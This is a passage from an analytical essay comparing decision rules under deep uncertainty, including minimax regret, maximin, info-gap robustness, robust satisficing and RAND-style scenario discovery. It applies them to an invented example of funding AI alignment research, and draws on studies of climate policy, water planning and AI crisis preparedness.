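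The switch happens because the pause raises the best possible result in the jump world from 45 to 70, which adds 25 points to every research programme's regret there. Each programme's largest regret is now in the jump world, so minimax regret compares the programmes only in that world and selects the hard-target programme, which does best there.

A committee member who wanted all the money to go to superintelligence research could exploit this by proposing a pause, knowing that the others would reject it. It may also be unclear whether a pause is possible. MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt, and many people doubt that they can. If governments ruled it out, a funder who followed the rule would have to move half of the budget back to near-term work, although nothing had changed in either field of research.

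Maximin doesn't have this problem, because each plan's score depends only on its own results. Adding the pause would change a maximin planner's choice, but only to the pause itself, whose worst result is 60.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply with Manski's distinction between two kinds of decision theory. In the first, theorists start with principles that sound compelling, such as the principle that an unwanted option shouldn't affect the choice between two others, and work out which decision rules satisfy them. In the second, which Manski prefers, they start with what the planner wants, the available plans and the possible states of the world, and work out what each choice would lead to. On the second approach, the planner needs to choose well from the one list of options they have, and consistency with choices from other lists isn't a goal in itself.

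Defenders of minimax regret can add that regret is meant to depend on what was achievable. Dominitz and Manski value it as a measure of how far a plan might be from the best one. A 37% chance of success after a capability jump is fairly good if no plan could have exceeded 45%, but poor if another plan offered 70%.

That explains why a planner should be less satisfied with the split after learning about the pause. It explains less well why the hard-target programme should overtake the split, since the planner won't choose the pause in either case. The reply works best if the list of plans already includes the best feasible one for every world. Later additions then can't raise the standard of comparison, so the ranking of the old plans doesn't change.

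### Leaving out what planners know

Neither rule uses probabilities, even when people know something about them. Suppose every forecaster agrees that the chance of a jump is below 12%. The near-term programme then has the highest expected value, whichever forecaster is right. Maximin still leads to the hard-target programme, and minimax regret to the split. If the true chance is 5%, the maximin planner gives up about 8 points of expected value and the minimax regret planner gives up 2.

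Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare and regulators can usually give a range. A planner can apply minimax regret to such a range. If one funder puts the chance of a jump at 10% and another puts it at 60%, they would choose different programmes by expected value. The table shows, for each estimate, how far each programme's expected value falls below the best programme's.

| Programme | Shortfall if the chance is 10% | Shortfall if the chance is 60% | Largest shortfall |
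|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Hard-target | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Split | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under the split, one funder gives up 1 point and the other 2, by their own estimates, which seems a small loss for an agreement. This version uses what the funders know and doesn't make them settle the rest. But rejected options can still change the result. With the pause on the list, the largest shortfall is 6.5 for the hard-target programme and 7 for the split, so the hard-target programme narrowly wins.

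### The list of worlds

Both rules also depend heavily on which worlds the planner lists. Dominitz and Manski point out that changing the list can markedly change the chosen action, even if the options, the goal and the rule stay the same. They warn against listing so few worlds that the planner assumes knowledge nobody has, or so many that the planner discards credible information. One way to limit the list is to apply the earlier test of whether a known mechanism could produce a jump.

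The two rules are sensitive to different additions to the decision problem. Suppose a planner adds a world in which the jump comes next year, before research on superintelligence has produced anything. In that world, the near-term programme has a 3% chance of success, the split 2% and the hard-target programme 1%. Maximin now selects the near-term programme, because a difference of 2 percentage points in a nearly hopeless world outweighs any differences in the other two worlds. Minimax regret still selects the split, because even the best plan achieves little in the added world, so no plan has much regret there.

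Adding a world in which the choice matters a great deal can change the result of minimax regret. Suppose a planner adds a gradual world with unusually dangerous near-term models, where the near-term programme scores 90, the split 60 and the hard-target programme 40. The largest regrets become 25 for the near-term programme, 30 for the split and 50 for the hard-target programme, so the rule now selects near-term work. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, a planner who thinks this world is improbable can only list it or leave it out.

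*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a similar effect in choosing medical treatments when some patients' results are missing. A planner using minimax regret gives everyone the same treatment only if that treatment is better whatever the missing results are. Similarly, if a budget can be divided freely between two research programmes, a funder using minimax regret will give some money to any programme that is best in at least one listed world.

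Giving every world an equal probability makes the answer depend on how finely the planner divides the worlds. With one gradual world and one jump world, the chance of a jump is 50% and the hard-target programme has the highest expected value. If the planner divides the gradual world into a slow one and a moderate one with the same results, the chance of a jump falls to a third and the split has the highest expected value instead. Maximin and minimax regret give the same answer before and after this division, because listing the same results twice changes neither the worst result nor the largest regret.

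### Regret as a feeling

Ord lists choosing a plan that minimises regret as one of the common mistakes in thinking about AI timelines. He means regret as a feeling. People fear looking like a "chump" when AI overtakes a long project, and this fear pushes them towards quicker ones.

Savage's regret is the difference between the best result available in a given situation and the result of the option chosen, so minimax regret can favor a different option from maximin. Suppose a slow project would do 10 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early, while a quick project would do 1 unit in either case. Maximin favors the quick project because its worst result is 1 unit, compared with 0 for the slow project. Minimax regret favors the slow project because its largest regret is 1 unit, compared with 9 for the quick project.

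| Project | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Minimax regret selects the slow project. Someone who chooses the quick project and turns out to have had plenty of time has lost 9 units, but probably won't feel foolish, because nobody sees the institution they could have built. Maximin selects the quick project, so in this example it leads to the same choice as the fear of looking foolish.

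Ord would also choose the slow project if the chance of early arrival were 20%, since its expected benefit would be 8 units and the quick project's would be 1. But he compares expected benefits rather than using Savage's rule. If early arrival were 95% likely, the slow project's expected benefit would be only half a unit, so his method would favour the quick one, while minimax regret would still favour the slow one. The portfolio of work that Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines* also depends on a broad spread of probabilities over dates, whereas Manski's mixture requires no probabilities.

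### A full application to climate policy

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses minimax regret on a problem with far more than two possible worlds. Economists disagree about how to model the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. The paper combines five projections of population, income and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. It treats each of the 100 resulting model structures as a possible world.

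For each structure, they calculated the best path of emissions cuts if that structure were true. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 structures and recorded how far each path fell short of the best path for that structure. Many of the models also have uncertain parameters with published probabilities. The researchers used those probabilities to average over the parameters, and used minimax regret only for the disagreements between structures.

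The minimax-regret path reaches net zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths get there later, and 30% only after 2100. Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 structures and reaches 2.6°C in the hottest case. The hottest case across all the paths is 5°C.

The result comes from an asymmetry like the one in the running example. Paths that emitted about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than was best had roughly four times the average regret of paths that emitted that much less, and their largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Most of the very large regrets came from worlds in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

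Rennels and colleagues also calculated a path that maximises average welfare with every structure equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to regret aversion. I'm not convinced that this explains all of it, because the candidate with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050. By their definitions, the best result in each world is a fixed number, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, and the two paths should have the same objective. A likely reason for the gap is that they optimised the equal-weights path freely but chose the other from only 100 candidates.

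The study largely avoids the objection about rejected options. Its list already contains the best path for each structure, so adding another path of emissions cuts couldn't raise the standard that each path is compared against. Adding a different kind of policy, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, still could.

Rennels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their paths are fixed at the start, so governments in the model cannot learn and change course. They also had few models of what it costs to cut emissions, and both versions they used come from the same one. The study therefore explores unexpectedly bad climate damage much more thoroughly than unexpectedly expensive emissions cuts, which may bias it towards fast cuts. An AI study could easily have the same bias if it included a dozen kinds of jump but only one estimate of what preparation costs.

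An AI version would also have far less prior modeling and evidence to draw on. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes how economists have revised DICE, the most popular climate-economy model, many times since William Nordhaus published it in 1992. DICE has equations for capital, carbon and temperature. Researchers can compare its climate part with more detailed models, and they found that the 2016 version was miscalibrated. Scientists' best estimate of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

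AI researchers have growth models for software efficiency, but no accepted equation linking a year of alignment research to the chance of aligning a system at a given capability level. They also lack a common scale for comparing plans. A climate policy can be stated as a percentage cut in emissions each year, whereas "work on superintelligence" could mean mathematics, experiments with current models or lobbying for a treaty.

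After three decades, climate economists still disagree most about how much damage warming would do. Martin Weitzman, for example, proposed changing the damage equation so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of the world's output, because the usual equation gave implausibly low damage at high temperatures. In an AI study, nearly every number would be that uncertain. Researchers could still combine three assumptions each about jumps, transfer and the productivity of research to get 27 possible worlds. But minimax regret depends on the largest regrets, so the most extreme guess might determine the final choice.

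## Info-gap robustness

A planner may have a best guess at the chance of a capability jump but very little confidence in it. Maximising expected value treats the guess as correct, while maximin and minimax regret ignore it. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for people in this position. The planner keeps the guess, decides what result is needed, and chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the guess and still achieve that result. In a post on Integration and Implementation Insights (2019), Ben-Haim describes the aim as "necessary outcomes over the widest range of surprise".

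### How the method works

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the method with a beam that rests on a support at each end. An engineer has an estimate of the load on the beam but doesn't know how far off it might be. The analysis has four steps:

1. Start from the best estimate of the load.
2. Surround it with ever-wider ranges of error. The range of size h contains every load that differs from the estimate by at most h at each point along the beam. Each range includes all the narrower ones, and nobody has to say how large h could get.
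3. Set a minimum acceptable result. Here, the beam must not break.
4. Find the largest h at which the beam holds under every load in the range. That h is the beam's *robustness*.

For an evenly loaded beam of length L that breaks at a bending moment M, the robustness is 8M ÷ L² minus the estimated load. If the beam is 4 metres long, M is 300 newton-metres and the estimated load is 100 newtons per metre (invented figures), the robustness is 150 − 100 = 50 newtons per metre. The beam would hold until the load reached 50% above the engineer's estimate.

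For a plan c, an uncertain quantity u and a minimum acceptable result r, the general formula is

robustness of c = max { h : [ min over u in U(h) of w(c, u) ] ≥ r }

where U(h) is the range of size h around the estimate and w(c, u) is the plan's result. If the plan misses the minimum even when the estimate is exactly right, its robustness is zero.

In the running example, let u be p, the chance of a jump, with a best estimate of 0.1. All three programmes do worse as p rises, so only underestimates of p matter. The near-term programme's expected value is 95 − 75p, which is at least 80 when p is at most 0.2. If the planner needs an expected value of 80, the programme's robustness is therefore 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

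| Minimum acceptable chance of avoiding catastrophe | Near-term | Split | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | **0.033** | 0.027 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.100 | **0.118** | 0.025 |
| 60 | 0.367 | 0.482 | **0.525** |

The choice of target depends on the minimum result the planner will accept. The near-term programme is the most robust if that minimum is above 83.75, the split if it is between about 66 and 83.75, and the hard-target programme if it is lower.

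Greater robustness also requires accepting a lower minimum expected value. At the estimate, the near-term programme has the highest expected value of the three, 87.5, but it has no robustness for a planner who needs all 87.5, because any increase in p would bring it below that minimum. Lowering the minimum by one point adds 0.013 to the robustness of the near-term programme, 0.018 to that of the split and 0.025 to that of the hard-target programme. The hard-target programme gains the most robustness per point, although its expected value at the estimate is the lowest.

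With only one uncertain quantity, the best estimate doesn't affect the ranking. Each programme's robustness is its break-even point (the highest value of p at which it still meets the minimum) minus the estimate, which is the same for all programmes, so the method amounts to comparing break-even points. A planner whose best estimate was 0.15 would subtract 0.05 from every non-zero entry in the table, replacing any negative result with zero, and no programme would overtake another.

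This also supports Ben-Haim's claim in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) that the more robust plan is often more likely to succeed, even though one can identify it without using probabilities. The split reaches 80 whenever p is at most 0.218, while the near-term programme reaches it only when p is at most 0.2. The split therefore succeeds whenever the near-term programme does, and also when p is between 0.2 and 0.218. Anyone should think the split at least as likely to reach 80, whatever they believe about p.

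### Where the minimum comes from

Ben-Haim's examples of a minimum include a regulator who requires that a system fail less than once in a million years, and a firm's owner who would be content with another forty years in business. The minimum for a beam is obvious because the beam either breaks or doesn't, but a chance of avoiding catastrophe has no such natural cut-off. A planner who requires an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe accepts a 20% chance of it, and it is hard to see why 20% would be tolerable and 21% not.

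A low minimum can also make the planner indifferent to large losses. A planner who needs only 60 will choose the hard-target programme, even though it is 6.5 points worse than the near-term one if the estimate is right. The choice protects them if p is between about 0.47 and 0.63, where the near-term programme would miss the minimum and the hard-target one would not.

The result of not going ahead might provide a less arbitrary minimum. In the invented example, a pause in AI development gave at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe in either world. A government that could bring about such a pause would have a reason to demand at least a 60% chance from any plan that involved building more capable systems. If the pause turned out to be impossible, the ranking of the research programmes at a given minimum would stay the same, because each one's robustness depends only on its own results,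 whereas under minimax regret the ranking could change.

Ben-Haim pairs robustness with *opportuneness*, the smallest error in the estimate that would make a much better result possible. Suppose a planner hopes for 90. The near-term programme reaches it if p is 0.033 lower than estimated, and the split reaches it if p is 0.064 lower. The hard-target programme can't reach it. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties, and thinks it is sometimes worth giving up a little robustness for a lot more opportuneness. At a minimum of 80, the split is only slightly more robust than the near-term programme, so a planner might reasonably prefer the near-term programme for its greater opportuneness.

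### Whether info-gap is maximin under another name

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision theory". His tone is harsh, but his two main objections are precise. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, first proves that the method is a case of maximin. The proof rewrites the search for the most robust plan as

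max over c and h of { min over u in U(h) of [ h if w(c, u) ≥ r, otherwise 0 ] }

This describes a game in which the planner names a plan and a size of error, h, and an opponent then picks the worst value of u within that error. The planner scores h if the plan still meets the minimum and zero if it doesn't. With a minimum of 80, a planner who names the split and an error of 0.118 scores 0.118. If they name 0.12, the opponent sets p at 0.22, which lowers the split's value to 79.9, and the planner scores zero. No other programme allows a higher score, so maximin selects the split, as info-gap does.

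Ben-Haim replies that analysts use the two methods to answer different questions. Maximin evaluates how bad the worst case is, so the analyst has to specify that case. An info-gap analysis measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable, which doesn't require knowing any limit on the error. Ben-Haim adds that the two methods sometimes lead to different policies.

Both are right about this. In the running example, ordinary maximin picks the hard-target programme whatever minimum result the planner needs, whereas info-gap can pick any of the three programmes, depending on that minimum. The choices differ because Sniedovich applies maximin to the size of the error, while the ordinary version applies it to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof undermines Ben-Haim's claim, in a 2006 book, that info-gap is "radically different from all current theories of decision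 under uncertainty", but it doesn't show that the method leads to bad decisions.

### Whether the search is too local

Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. The search starts at the estimate and stops at the first value where the best plan fails, so values further out cannot affect the answer. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little better than a wild guess, and there is no reason to think the truth lies near it. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) identifies info-gap robustness with the "radius of stability", which engineers have used since the 1960s to measure robustness to small disturbances around a known operating point. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) calls this measure "utterly unsuitable" where the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which possibilities are more likely.

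His own example is an investor who divides money between two assets and needs an average value of at least 10 per unit. If the investor estimates the assets' future values at 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% into the first. If the estimates are 20 and 10, everything should go into the first, and if they are 10 and 20, everything should go into the second. An investor who had no idea of the values would let a guess decide the whole portfolio.

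Ben-Haim answers that starting from an estimate doesn't make the theory local. The greater a plan's robustness, the further from the estimate the analyst can trust the plan, and the analyst has to judge whether that robustness is small or large.

The answer is fair but incomplete, and the running example shows how to use it. At a minimum of 60, the hard-target programme meets the requirement for every p up to 0.625, so two funders who put the chance of a jump at 10% and 60% could both accept it. At a minimum of 85, the near-term programme ranks first with a robustness of 0.033, but it fails once p passes 0.133, so the funder at 60% has no reason to care about its rank. A planner therefore has to compare the robustness with the range over which informed people disagree, which ranking the plans does not do.

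### Adding uncertainty about transfer

The estimate begins to matter when the planner is unsure about a second quantity, as in Sniedovich's portfolio. The obvious one here is transfer. About 21% of the near-term programme's success in a gradual world carries over to a jump world (20 out of 95). Call this share t. The programme's expected value is then

95(1 − p) + 95tp = 95 − 95p(1 − t)

which gives the old formula when t is 0.21. To keep things simple, assume that the hard-target programme's results don't depend on t, that the planner needs 76, and that the funder has to back one of these two programmes. (The split would beat both of them if only p were uncertain.) An error of size h now means that p may be higher than estimated by h and t may be lower by h, both at once.

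| Assumptions | Near-term | Hard-target |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates p = 0.1 and t = 0.21, with only p uncertain | **0.153** | 0.125 |
| Same estimates, with p and t equally uncertain | 0.120 | **0.125** |
| Same estimates, with errors in t half as large as errors in p | **0.133** | 0.125 |
| Equally uncertain, but the estimate of t is 0.3 | **0.139** | 0.125 |
| Equally uncertain, but the estimate of p is 0.2 | **0.041** | 0.025 |

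Each change in the assumptions from the second row changes which programme wins. The result in the last row is perverse, because a planner who comes to think a jump *more* likely switches to the programme that ignores jumps. With p already at 0.2, a small error is enough to make either programme fail, so the search ends before transfer, t, has fallen very far. This favours the near-term programme, whose main weakness is low transfer.

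The third row depends on how the planner weighs errors in the chance of a jump against errors in transfer. These are different quantities, so there is no right answer to how large an error in one counts as equal to an error of 0.1 in the other. Ben-Haim lets engineers scale the errors when they know something relevant, for example that turbulence makes the load on the middle of a beam harder to predict than the load at its ends. Alignment researchers know much less. In the oversight experiments, success rates varied widely between games with the same capability gap, which suggests that errors in transfer could easily be large, but not how large they are relative to errors in the chance of a jump.

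Hayes, Barry and colleagues reached a similar judgement in 2013 after reviewing how ecologists had used the method. According to extracts on Sniedovich's *Info-Gap Decision Theory Campaign* page, they were concerned about its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local search, arbitrary choices about how to model errors, and analysts bringing in ideas of plausibility as they went along. They advised ecologists against using the method by default.

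### Whether a large jump lies outside the search

When the uncertain quantity is the chance of a jump, each programme's expected value always includes its result if the jump happens, and the planner varies only the weight given to that result.

The case is different if the planner is unsure how *large* a jump might be. Suppose we measure a jump by how many years of ordinary progress arrive between one safety check and the next. The best estimate is zero, and each programme's result falls steadily as the jump grows, reaching the table's figure for the jump world at five years. The near-term programme then loses 15 points per year of jump, and the hard-target programme loses 8. If the planner needs a result of at least 80, the near-term programme is good enough for jumps of up to one year and the hard-target programme for jumps of up to about seven and a half months, so the near-term programme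 is more robust at this requirement.

What happens after a five-year jump does not affect that answer. If the near-term programme had no chance of success after such a jump, instead of 20%, but its results for jumps of up to a year stayed the same, its robustness would still be one year. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) describes a vast "No Man's Land" of possibilities that may have no effect on the result.

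The search covers larger jumps when the planner accepts a lower minimum result. If the planner needs 60, the hard-target programme wins and is good enough for jumps of up to about three years. The search reaches five years only if the planner will accept 45, the most any programme can achieve for a jump that large. So the search leaves out large jumps whenever the planner insists on a good result, which somebody worried mainly about large jumps could easily miss.

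Sniedovich recommends repeating the analysis from other starting points. A planner who started from a five-year jump and needed 40 would find that only the hard-target programme passed. But the planner would then have two answers and have to decide how seriously to take each. They could use the earlier test of whether a known mechanism could produce such a jump, though Hayes and colleagues thought this sort of judgement about plausibility didn't belong in the theory.

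Nobody seems to have published an info-gap study of AI safety research programmes. Perhaps the closest parallel is a study by Hall, Lempert and colleagues, whose abstract appears in another of Sniedovich's reviews. They applied info-gap and a rival method to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might respond abruptly past some threshold.

### Good enough over the widest range of cases

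Info-gap is one version of *robust satisficing*, a broader rule for choosing the option that is good enough over the widest range of cases. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something that meets a set standard. Robust satisficing doesn't require a best estimate, so a planner can apply it to the whole range of possibilities and avoid the complaint about local search.

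Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, give a philosophical analysis of robust satisficing, mainly in the form that analysts at the research organisation RAND have recommended for long-term policy. They see its appeal as a reaction to plans built on one best guess, which may be excellent if the guess is right but catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. Maximin over a set of probabilities has the opposite fault, because it judges a plan only by the most pessimistic member of the set, whereas robust satisficing takes every member into account.

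Their first challenge is that the rule may rely on hidden probabilities. To say that a plan is good enough in more cases, the planner needs a way to measure how many cases there are. In the running example, suppose the planner counts every value of p from 0 to 1 equally. At a minimum of 80, the near-term programme is good enough over 20% of that range, the split over 22% and the hard-target programme over 12.5%. But if those equal weights represent how likely each value of p is to be correct, they imply a 50% chance of a jump. The planner has then assumed a probability after all, and could have used it to maximise expected value, which would have led to the hard-target programme.

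Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence. On one view of evidence, when the facts are too thin to support a single probability, no probability in the set is the correct one. The right attitude is represented by the whole set, so measuring part of it is not a claim about how likely the truth is to lie there. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they point out that people who use the rule often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The defence fails when the cases are possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one future will happen. A planner who compares the number of futures in which each programme works is treating those futures as equally likely, or nearly so.

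Their second challenge is to explain why a plan should be good enough in many cases instead of *best* in many cases. In the 1960s, the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed choosing the plan that is best in the most cases. In the running example, the near-term programme is best over 15% of the range of p, the split over about 32% and the hard-target programme over about 53%, so Starr's rule selects the hard-target programme.

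Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, in which each probability is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can take votes from each other. Suppose the hard-target programme comes in two nearly identical versions, each very slightly better than the other over half of the range where they beat everything else. Each version gets about 27% of the vote, and the split wins with 32%, although nobody has learned anything new about the split. Under robust satisficing, voters approve every candidate that meets the minimum, so adding a near-copy takes no votes from the original.

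This works only if the minimum is a fixed number. RAND's analysts usually define "good enough" as low regret, which brings back the problem that a rejected option can change the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad reject that definition for this reason, and also because an outcome can be catastrophic even when regret is zero. If nobody could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the Earth uninhabitable, every option would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

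They concede that approval voting may be better than naming one favourite but worse than some other system that needs no minimum. They regard this as the biggest obstacle to justifying the rule. A series of two-way votes is one such system. In the running example, the hard-target programme beats the near-term one over 71% of the range of p and beats the split over 53%. However, if the planner leaves out every p above 0.6, the split beats both programmes by at least three to one. The result therefore depends on which probabilities the planner includes, and choosing a voting system doesn't settle that.

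## Scenario discovery

A planner who uses robust satisficing counts the cases in which a plan is good enough. The RAND analysts who recommend it also ask what the bad cases have in common. Their wider approach is called *robust decision making*. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis "backward".

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They mark the futures in which it fails, then search for a few conditions that describe most of the failures, a step called *scenario discovery*. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that a "scenario" here means a weakness of a particular plan, so two plans for the same future can have different scenarios. Analysts normally start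 with a forecast instead and recommend the plan that suits it, but people may disagree about the forecast and never discuss plans, or agree on a wrong forecast and choose a plan that fails.

### How the search works

Suppose a funder wants to test the near-term programme and is unsure about four quantities. The ranges and results below are invented.

- **Size of the jump:** 0 to 5 years of ordinary progress between one safety check and the next.
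- **Time between checks:** 1 to 12 months.
- **Transfer:** 0 to 100% of a method's effect remains after a five-year jump.
- **Lead time:** 1 to 10 years to replace a method that has stopped working.

A computer draws 1,000 combinations, spread evenly over these ranges, and each combination is one future. A model then calculates the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each future. If J is the size of the jump and t is transfer, the main part of the model might be

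chance of avoiding catastrophe = 95 − 19 × (1 − t) × J

This gives a 95% chance without a jump and a 20% chance after a five-year jump with 21% transfer, as in the running example. Smaller terms for the other two quantities add or subtract a few points. The funder counts a future as a failure if the chance is below 50%, though analysts can also define failure by regret. The near-term programme fails in 200 of the 1,000 futures.

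Most analysts look for the pattern with the *patient rule induction method*, or PRIM, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every future, and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice at the top or bottom of one quantity's range. With four quantities, there are eight possible slices at each step, and PRIM removes the one that most raises the share of failures in the box. If none of the 100 futures with the smallest jumps are failures, removing them raises that share from 20% to 22%. If 14 of the 100 futures with the shortest lead times are failures, removing those raises it only to about 21%, so PRIM would cut off the small jumps rather than the short lead times.

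The method is called patient because each cut is small, which limits the damage from one poor choice. After about sixteen cuts, each removing a tenth of the remaining futures, roughly 180 are left. PRIM then tries adding thin slices back, in case it has cut too much.

Analysts judge a box by two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

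Machine learning researchers call these recall and precision, as *REDS* (2019) points out. Here are four descriptions that the funder might compare:

| Condition | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Jump above 2.75 years | 450 | 180 | 90% | 40% |
| Jump above 2.75 years and transfer below 40% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and lead time above 5 years | 100 | 95 | 48% | 95% |

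"Large jump and low transfer" describes three-quarters of the failures, and five out of six futures that fit the description are failures. Adding the third condition makes the description more exact but leaves out more than half of the failures. No formula determines which row is best. Analysts also want a description that people can remember, which can conflict with both measures. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the most widely used software, the first box contains nothing but cases of interest, but it captures only 51% of them and needs conditions on six factors.

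A box also has straight sides, so it may not match the shape of the region where failures occur. By the formula above, a five-year jump with 50% transfer is a failure that the two conditions miss, while a three-year jump with 35% transfer meets both conditions and isn't a failure. Analysts can search again among the failures they missed, or rotate the box, though a rotated box is harder to explain. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) found that an algorithm that makes slanted cuts did no better than the established ones.

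The rule for choosing slices also matters, especially when a factor comes in categories, such as which company is ahead. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) gives an example with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest. The simplest rule removes a whole category and loses five of the runs of interest. A rule that accounts for how much data each cut removes takes a thinner slice instead.

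### Which jumps would defeat the plan

Two funders who put the chance of a jump at 10% and 60% can run this search together without settling their disagreement, because they can start by finding which jumps would defeat the near-term programme instead of estimating how likely a jump is. These are mainly jumps of more than 2.75 years when less than 40% of a method's effect carries over. A one-year jump never defeats the programme in the main formula, even if none of the effect carries over.

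Probability comes back when the funders choose between programmes, but they can now ask about something more specific. Suppose the near-term programme has an average success rate of 36% in the futures inside the box and 79% outside it, while the split programme has 46% and 76%. The split programme is then better only if the two conditions have more than about a 23% chance of holding together. The first funder thinks even a jump of any size has only a 10% chance. The second might give a large jump the full 60% but expect such low transfer in only 30% of those cases, which makes 18%. Both should choose the near-term programme, although they still disagree about jumps as much as before. (The averages still treat the futures inside each group as equally likely.)

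More frequent testing makes the jumps smaller, but the computer drew the time between checks and the size of the jumps independently, which hid this connection. The absence of time between checks from the discovered conditions therefore doesn't show that frequent testing is useless, though the funders might read it that way.

### A water plan in Southern California

RAND used the method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but it didn't consider climate change. RAND began testing the plan two years later. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 futures and counted a failure whenever the cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

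The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. Three of the six uncertain quantities explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in how much of it reached the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If only one or two of these happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

The agency could then look for changes that would help if all three occurred. Just letting it revise the same plan as conditions changed cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water for dry years, which cut them to 25. According to RAND, even local people who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

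This is RAND's account of its own work, and the drop from 120 failures to 25 occurred in simulation, so it doesn't show how much money the agency has saved. But it does show how planners can repair a plan that failed in most futures, without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

### Attempts to use the method for AI

For AI, there have been more proposals than results. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for using these methods on AI policy and outlines a model in which simulated developers, regulators and AI systems respond to one another, but it doesn't build the model.

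Drescher (2026), in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, so that think tanks could use PRIM to find where their policies fail. As of June 2026, Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Drescher compares ordinary planning to preparing a whole Othello game around the opponent's most likely moves and having to improvise after the first surprise, and thinks it would be better to test a general strategy in billions of games and learn which positions it handles badly.

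The comparison with Othello makes the method look easier than it is. A computer can simulate Othello perfectly because its rules are known, but nobody knows the rules that connect alignment research to a safe superintelligence. Drescher lists ways the project could backfire, such as several think tanks adapting the same model and all making the same mistake. Drescher thinks it far-fetched that a subtle flaw could produce catastrophically bad advice without policy experts noticing. That may be right for a policy on chip exports, but experts on alignment have no accepted answer to check the advice against.

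*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making as an alternative to disputed forecasts. It also proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file their plans for specified emergencies. The paper includes no simulation.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closer to an application in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked which abilities a government would need in many different AI crises, such as the power to shut down a data centre. They collected 28 scenarios of loss of control, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For variety, they looked for scenarios that differed on a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI had begun to improve itself. Team members then judged whether each ability would help, whether the government could use it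 in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it.

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they say they consider the resulting ranking tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only measures that could decisively change a crisis, containing a deployed AI system came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%.

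Their scenarios came from people, so the results depend on which scenarios the team happened to collect. They mention an earlier American list of 15 national emergencies, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list of abilities that planners drew up from it was therefore skewed towards terrorism. No published study seems to have used scenario discovery to compare alignment research programmes.

### Written scenarios and role-play

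People also test AI policies by writing a single detailed story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each company or government would act that way.

The forecasters say that while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

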